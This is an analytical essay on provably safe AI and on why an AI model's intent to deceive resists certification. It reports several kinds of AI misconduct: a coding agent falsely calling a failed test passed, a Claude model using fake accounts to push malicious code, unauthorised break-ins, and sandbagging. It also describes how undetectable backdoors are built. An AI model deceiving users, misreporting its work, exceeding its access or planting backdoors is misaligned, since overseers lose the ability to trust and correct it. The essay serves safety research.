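In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to protect much of society's infrastructure with safety proofs. They argue that even a superintelligent AI "can't do what's provably impossible", and that people can check its proofs with little computation and without trusting it. Their plan includes hardware that runs only programs with safety proofs, and secure devices that check for compliance before a drone takes off or a laboratory machine starts.

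One proposal for proof requirements gives the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. The requirements are meant to block the attack at every stage: the AI would not design the virus, the processors would not run an uncertified AI, the DNA synthesis machine would not make the virus, and the drones would not spread it.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect most programs with safety proofs to be ordinary code, because the inner workings of neural networks are too messy to verify. AI would turn what a network has learned into such code and prove the code correct. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the same approach, describes a small example in which a network had learned to add. An automatic method turned the network's algorithm into Python code, and researchers proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those the network never saw in training.

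Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader framework that also allows for uncertainty. It has three parts: a *world model*, which is a system model that includes the AI's surroundings; a safety specification; and a verifier. They rank the options for each part by how much safety it would provide:

| Part | Lowest levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|
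| World model | none, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | a model proved to agree with the laws of physics, or a claim that holds in every possible world |
| Specification | none, or the intuitions of human judges | a complete formal account of everything people might want |
| Verifier | none, or improvised tests | a proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

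In this framework, the world model can list everything people might do rather than predict exactly what they will do. The proof then has to cover every possibility on the list, just as the tank proof covers any water use between 0 and 30 litres a minute. A wider range is more likely to include what people actually do, but it makes the proof harder and may rule out every useful action.

### The problem of harm in an open world

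Critics point out that nobody has an adequate mathematical description of the threats that matter most. In DNA synthesis, for example, "this machine never makes a sequence on this list" is a precise claim, and Dalrymple and colleagues count building such a machine among the goals that don't need a complicated specification. But an attacker might use a new virus whose sequence isn't on the list, or order harmless-looking pieces and join them elsewhere.

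The claim "This machine never makes anything that harms people" would cover those cases, but proving it requires predicting what an unfamiliar virus would do in a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares what the proposals require to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

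Harmful advice is even harder to specify, because the harm depends on who reads the advice and what they do with it. An easily measured substitute, such as a list of banned words, may work until a capable system searches for answers that satisfy it. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider forbidding advice that the AI itself believes is harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to identify a model's beliefs.

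Another objection is that anyone relying on a proof needs to know that it describes the machine in front of them. A certified synthesis machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden modification, so people would have to keep inspecting it.

Proponents reply that people can include their uncertainty in the calculation. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This is correct, but the guarantee weakens quickly as n grows. If ε is one in a thousand, the bound falls to 37 percent after 1,000 steps, which is less than 17 hours for the water tank. Guaranteeing a year of safe operation with 99 percent probability would require ε to be below about one in 52 million per minute. People would also have to estimate ε from experience, and a checker can't confirm their estimate. Kang and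 Kim similarly argue that, in all learning from data, a machine can check that a conclusion follows from the records, but not that the records represent the world correctly.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that people can't inspect or use in a proof.

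Proponents' best reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so people can measure or monitor them, as with the tank's sensor. Proponents can also avoid some undefined concepts by specifying the behaviour of a whole system. For example, "the car never hits anything" can be precise even though nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image. The proof would still need an assumption about how often the car's vision system fails.

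### What the programmes had delivered by late 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run since mid-2024. Dalrymple led it at first. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could safely manage physical systems such as electricity grids, with a "gatekeeper" checking the AI's proofs.

In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the programme would no longer fund a team to train its own specialised AI. Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the £18 million for this work to general tools for modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme later cancelled its planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity its main focus.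 Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, adds that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely.

The funded physical applications were at an early stage. One team working on medicine supplies had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses. It was building and testing tools with industrial partners. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several of the theory projects as closed and others as still active. The programme was still accepting applications for cybersecurity work, but ARIA expected to fund only a few projects this way.

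The change of focus makes sense because cybersecurity claims are easier to state precisely and the models of the systems involved are better. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall protecting connections between parts of critical infrastructure. In an earlier American programme, verified software including seL4 had already withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter that can carry a crew.

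The programme is due to end in late 2027. The plan relies on AI agents to write most of the models and proofs. People don't have to trust those agents blindly, but Ammann considers it an open question how useful they will be, since that still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. Ammann also does not assume that better tools will remove the need for other safety work.

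## Why claims about a model's intent resist certification

People want to know an AI model's intent as well as its behavior, because a model that aims to mislead its users might behave well until it has a good opportunity. The claim "this model does not intend to deceive its users" covers every conversation the model could have, just as the claim that a buffer never overflows covers every input the program could receive. But anyone can confirm an overflow by running the program on the input that causes it. If a model makes a false statement, people can read the whole transcript and still disagree about whether it was a deception, a mistake or a habit. A checker would need a definition that settles such cases.

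### Definitions of intention and deception

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention with a *causal model*, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. They add the agent's beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the outcome not depended on its action.

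Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build on this in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In their version, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once that outcome was guaranteed. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he wouldn't have started the fire if he were sure to get it anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, since he would have started the fire even if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway. When an agent has several reasons, the definition applies to a set of outcomes that meet this condition together, provided no smaller set of them would.

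The new version also corrects a fault in the 2018 definition, under which a video app could intend its user to fall asleep with a video running just because that was the best outcome for the app. Ward and colleagues prove that under their definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that it believes its decision causes.

Under a definition Ward and co-authors gave in 2023, an agent deceives someone if it intentionally causes them to hold a false belief that it does not hold itself. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates intention with a game. A defender is usually strong but occasionally weak, and an attacker sees only whether the defender stands firm or retreats. The defender always stands firm to look strong. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the defender would switch to the honest policy of retreating when weak, so it stands firm with the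 intention of preventing an attack.

### What a checker would check

Suppose a coding agent runs a test, which fails, and reports that the test passed. The user believes the report and accepts the work. In one possible model of this agent, accepted work is worth 10 to it and making a false report costs it 1:

| Report | What the user believes and does | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| "passed" | believes the test passed, accepts the work | 10 − 1 = 9 |
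| "failed" | believes the test failed, rejects the work | 0 |
| "failed", with the user's belief fixed | believes the test passed anyway, accepts the work | 10 |

The honest report is worse than the false one when nothing is held fixed (0 against 9), but better when the belief is held fixed (10 against 9). The agent therefore intended to cause the belief. This was deception, because the belief was false and the agent had seen the test fail. A very short program could check these two comparisons.

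But other models of the agent predict exactly the same report:

| Model of the agent | Did it intend the user to believe the test passed? | Deception? |
|---|---|---|
| It values accepted work | yes | yes |
| Training has made writing "passed" worth 9 to it, whatever the user believes | no, since the honest report is worth 0 even with the belief fixed | no |
| It values accepted work but misread the log and believes the test passed | yes | no |

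The checker can confirm the reasoning in each row but not which row describes the agent. The causal model and the utilities are a system model of the agent, and there is no agreed method for determining them from a network's weights.

The choice of variables can also change the result. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man stops it before it can kill five others. If the causal model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person intended the collision but not the death. If a single variable stands for both, the person intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention is "very much model dependent". The result also depends on which alternatives the action is compared with. A person who takes a well-paid job intends to earn the money if the alternative was no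 job, but not if it was another job with the same pay.

Even with an agreed model, checking intent can take a lot of computation. With 20 outcomes, 524,288 sets contain the outcome in question, and any of them might be the agent's reason for acting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem is harder than SAT, but they expect only a few outcomes to matter in practice. Limiting each set to at most three outcomes would leave 191 sets to check.

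Some claims that an agent does *not* intend an outcome are much easier to certify. In a diagram of the causal model, an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. If no such path goes through the user's beliefs, the agent can't intend to deceive the user, and a checker can search the diagram to confirm that there is no such path. This could be the case for an AI prover whose whole reward comes from a kernel's verdict, with no person involved.

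But that diagram describes the reward used in training, and a trained network may pursue something else. Researchers found this with an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, the agent ignored it and continued to the end of the level.

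### Testing for intention

Ward and colleagues propose a test for agents whose beliefs and utilities are unknown. The tester guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. In the CoinRun experiment, one agent didn't change course when it could have the coin immediately, so the coin alone was not the reason for its route. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, did change course, so it had intended to get the coin.

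Ward and colleagues prove that this test gives the same answer as their definition if two conditions hold. The agent must choose the best policy under every possible change to its situation, and it must change its policy only when that gives it strictly higher utility. The first condition covers every possible change, so a finite number of tests can't prove it. The tester also needs the same causal model as the agent. Even for CoinRun, checking every relevant set of outcomes was infeasible.

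The test gives an odd result for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, when a user asked, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so by the simple version of the test it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with explosives until the user named C-4, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have understood all along, and the extra sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. If so, it may have intended to teach the user.

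### Disputes about real incidents

The same problem arises when developers investigate serious misbehaviour. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

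Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the newer models realising they were being tested. Both explanations predict the same good behaviour in this test, so repeating it wouldn't settle the disagreement, but a test that the models couldn't distinguish from ordinary use might.

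A model's intent also depends on its beliefs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Ward and colleagues discuss a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was. Similarly, a model that believed everything was simulated didn't intend to break into a real company. To apply the definition, investigators first have to establish what the model believed.

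Judging a model's intent can be difficult even for its developer. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic sent Congress a letter saying the incidents were best explained by the configuration error "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked the letter back.

The models' actions are easier to establish than their intent. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is good evidence that such break-ins were rare, but the reviewer was a large AI model from the same family, so the search lacked the protection of a small checker.

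### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that even extensive testing and inspection won't always reveal behaviour that a model's builder has hidden on purpose. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network that decides on loan applications. The network works well in the bank's tests, but the company has given it a *backdoor*. With a secret key, the company can slightly alter any rejected application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the network approves it.

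One way to build a backdoor uses *digital signatures*. Whoever has the secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can feasibly forge one. The company proceeds as follows:

1. It treats some digits of each application as a message and others as a possible signature.
2. It adds a part to the network that checks the signature with the public key.
3. If the signature is valid, this part takes over and gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise the original network's answer stands.

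The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the altered network differs from the original. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore prove that no efficient tester can find such an application, however the company trained the network. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. The proof assumes only the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptography relies on the same assumption. Someone who studies the network's weights might still notice the part that checks signatures.

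A different construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can inspect the weights. It applies to networks with a single layer of cosine units, whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed during training. The company draws these weights from a distribution with a pattern hidden in a secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. The network's answer depends only on whether a weighted sum of the cosines is positive, so the answer reverses too. The theorem is that no efficient program can tell such a network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training data, if certain problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one layer of ReLU units, based on a different assumption.

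These results also limit robustness certificates. Suppose a sound, efficient program could certify most honest networks of this kind against input changes as large as those the key makes. It could never certify a backdoored network, because every input to such a network has a nearby input with the opposite answer. The program would therefore distinguish the two kinds of network, which the theorem rules out.

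More training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method.

The theorems don't rule out evidence from the builder. An honest company could give the bank a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, since a dishonest company needs to tamper only with those. The bank could supply these numbers itself, or several servers could generate them together in a way that requires only one server to be honest. Such a proof works only if the bank knows which training program it wants. If it is paying for the company's expertise as well as its computers, there may be no agreed program to check.

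Given enough time, a verifier can also still prove an exact claim about how one network behaves near one input. The bank can also add different random noise to many copies of each application and average the network's answers. This defeats a backdoor triggered by changes much smaller than the noise. However, more noise makes the network less accurate, and a company that knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

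Goldwasser and colleagues assume a builder who hides the backdoor deliberately, so their theorems are not evidence that ordinary training produces hidden aims. Their result on backdoors that stay hidden even under full inspection covers much simpler networks than current language models. Still, that result means nobody can certify models in general just by examining them and finding nothing.

### Looking for what a model knows

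Researchers also try to find out what a network represents internally. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center described a central difficulty, which it called *eliciting latent knowledge*. Suppose a network that predicts the sensor readings in the greenhouse tank has learned to recognise when the sensor freezes, because doing so improves its predictions. Researchers would like a *reporter*, a program that reads the network's internal numbers and answers questions such as "is the tank about to overflow?" They train it on cases where they know the answer.

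Two different reporters would pass this training. One translates what the network represents about the water, while the other predicts what a person who saw the readings would believe. Their answers differ only when the readings mislead people, and people can't provide correct answers for those cases unless they discover the fault some other way.

A *probe* is usually a small classifier trained on a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. To build one for deception, researchers collect honest and deceptive answers, record the activations for each, and train the probe to tell them apart. Its accuracy measures only how well it does this on those examples. If the deceptive examples all came from role-playing exercises, the probe may have learned to recognise role-play instead of deception.

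When deception is rare, even an accurate probe can flag mostly honest answers. Suppose it catches 99 percent of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones, and that one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million answers, it would flag 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and 9,999 honest ones, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. The probe would still help in choosing which answers to investigate, since it would narrow a million answers to about 10,000.

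A verifier could prove an exact claim about a probe, such as that its score stays below the alarm threshold for every input in some range. The proof would be about the score, and the link between the score and deception would still come from the training examples. Compact proofs combine interpretability with real certificates, but so far they have covered only the accuracy of small models on tasks with known right answers.

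### Heuristic arguments as a weaker certificate

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes *heuristic arguments*, which fall between proofs and statistical tests. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by reasoning about its structure, and treats two things as independent unless there is a known reason not to. Unlike a proof, it can turn out to be wrong when someone points out a connection it left out.

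Mathematicians have long used such arguments. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions one that Erdős and Ulam published in 1971 for Fermat's Last Theorem. A simple argument of this kind estimates how many solutions aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ should have. About A pairs of whole numbers have A as their larger member, and their sums aⁿ + bⁿ are roughly as large as Aⁿ. Near Aⁿ, about one number in nAⁿ⁻¹ is an nth power. If the sums are no more likely to be nth powers than other numbers of that size, the expected number of solutions is about A divided by nAⁿ⁻¹:

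| n | Expected solutions with larger number A | Total over all A | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | infinite | infinite |
| 3 | 1/(3A) | infinite, but growing very slowly | 0 |
| 4 | 1/(4A²) | about 0.4 | 0 |

The estimate is reasonable for squares and fourth powers but wrong for cubes, where it predicts four or five solutions with a and b up to a million and there are none. The equation for cubes has a structure that prevents the sums from being cubes, and an argument about this structure should replace the first estimate.

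Christiano and colleagues want a *heuristic estimator*, a procedure that takes a precisely defined quantity and a list of arguments and returns an estimate. The estimate may change when someone adds an argument. For an AI model, the quantity could be how often it produces a certain kind of output, including on inputs too rare for tests to find. Such an estimator could help with the small, patternless errors that weaken worst-case proofs about networks, because independent errors mostly cancel out.

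Nobody has yet found a satisfactory estimator. Christiano and colleagues show that a simple attempt fails, and their main open problem is whether an estimator can accept the intuitively valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones. A checker could eventually confirm that an estimate follows from the listed arguments, but not that the list includes every important one. Backdoors are a difficult case because the builder has hidden the kind of connection that an estimator would need to take into account. An efficient estimator would in general give the same estimates for a network with the second kind of backdoor as for a network with no backdoor.

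Even a perfect estimator would need a definition of the output to look for. It could estimate how often a model's output describes a failed test as passed, but estimating how often the model *intends* to mislead would again require a causal model of its aims.

### Impossible, undefined or too expensive

The obstacles to certifying intent are of different kinds, and only some of them are permanent:

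| Obstacle | Kind | What could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| No method decides what every program will do, as Turing and Rice proved | impossible | a proof about one particular system |
| No efficient inspection finds every backdoor | impossible for the networks covered by the theorems, if the cryptographic assumptions hold | evidence about how the builder trained the network |
| Two aims may lead to the same behaviour in every test people can run | impossible to settle from those tests | evidence from inside the network |
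| Nobody has an agreed way to derive a causal model of an agent's aims from its weights | undefined | a definition, with reasons to accept it |
| Nobody knows which heuristic arguments an estimator should accept | undefined | a satisfactory estimator |
| Checking every set of outcomes, or proving how a large model was trained | too expensive | simpler causal models, cheaper cryptographic proofs |

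None of these results proves that a particular model's honesty can never be certified. The undefined items matter most for now, because faster computers and better provers won't help until people know what to prove.

### Restricting actions instead

Some people reply that nobody needs to know a model's intentions if the model can't do harm. Proof checking already works this way, and an action gate, like the one that protects the family's passport, applies the same idea to agents. This approach would also have helped in the AISI test. Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time, but AISI has since changed that.

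However, the restriction has to work in the real system. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models were already supposed to have no internet access. A restriction also needs a precise description of the harmful actions. A gate can block payments to unknown accounts, but it can't detect a misleading paragraph in a report, for the same reasons that nobody can certify a chatbot's advice.

*Sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it could, is especially hard to restrict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats "diffuse sandbagging" separately from other threats. A model helping with safety research might do slightly worse work on hundreds of tasks without breaking a rule on any of them. A checker can still reject a bad proof, but research also involves choosing which experiments to run and which results to mention. Poor choices look the same whether or not they are deliberate,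 so people who rely on this work still have reason to care about intent.

### How a developer argues that its models are safe

Developers currently support claims about their models' aims with written arguments that outsiders review. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues put the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The evaluation group METR reviewed that report, and METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a later one about Claude Opus 4.6.

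Anthropic's August 2026 report divides the argument into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and which nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support that second claim:

| Evidence | What Anthropic concludes about such misalignment |
|---|---|
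| experience with earlier Anthropic models | unlikely |
| experiments with training designed to produce misalignment | somewhat unlikely |
| the way Anthropic trained these particular models | somewhat unlikely |
| an assessment of the models' alignment | unlikely |

The overall conclusion is stronger than any of the four considerations behind it, so it depends on how independent they are. Their agreement is weaker evidence if one problem could affect several of them, as when two kernels share a mistake. If models recognise tests, that could be such a problem, since both the experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment rely partly on observed behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

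If someone wrote the eight claims in a formal language, a kernel could check whether the conclusion follows from them. People would still have to judge whether each claim is true. One claim is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. seL4's developers make a similar assumption, that their list of conditions is complete.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

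Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker to them than the published evidence did.

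Jurkovic and colleagues therefore rely more on what the models can't do than on what they intend. People can test capabilities more directly than aims, although a model that deliberately underperforms could distort those tests too. The argument will need new evidence for each more capable model, and Anthropic warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.
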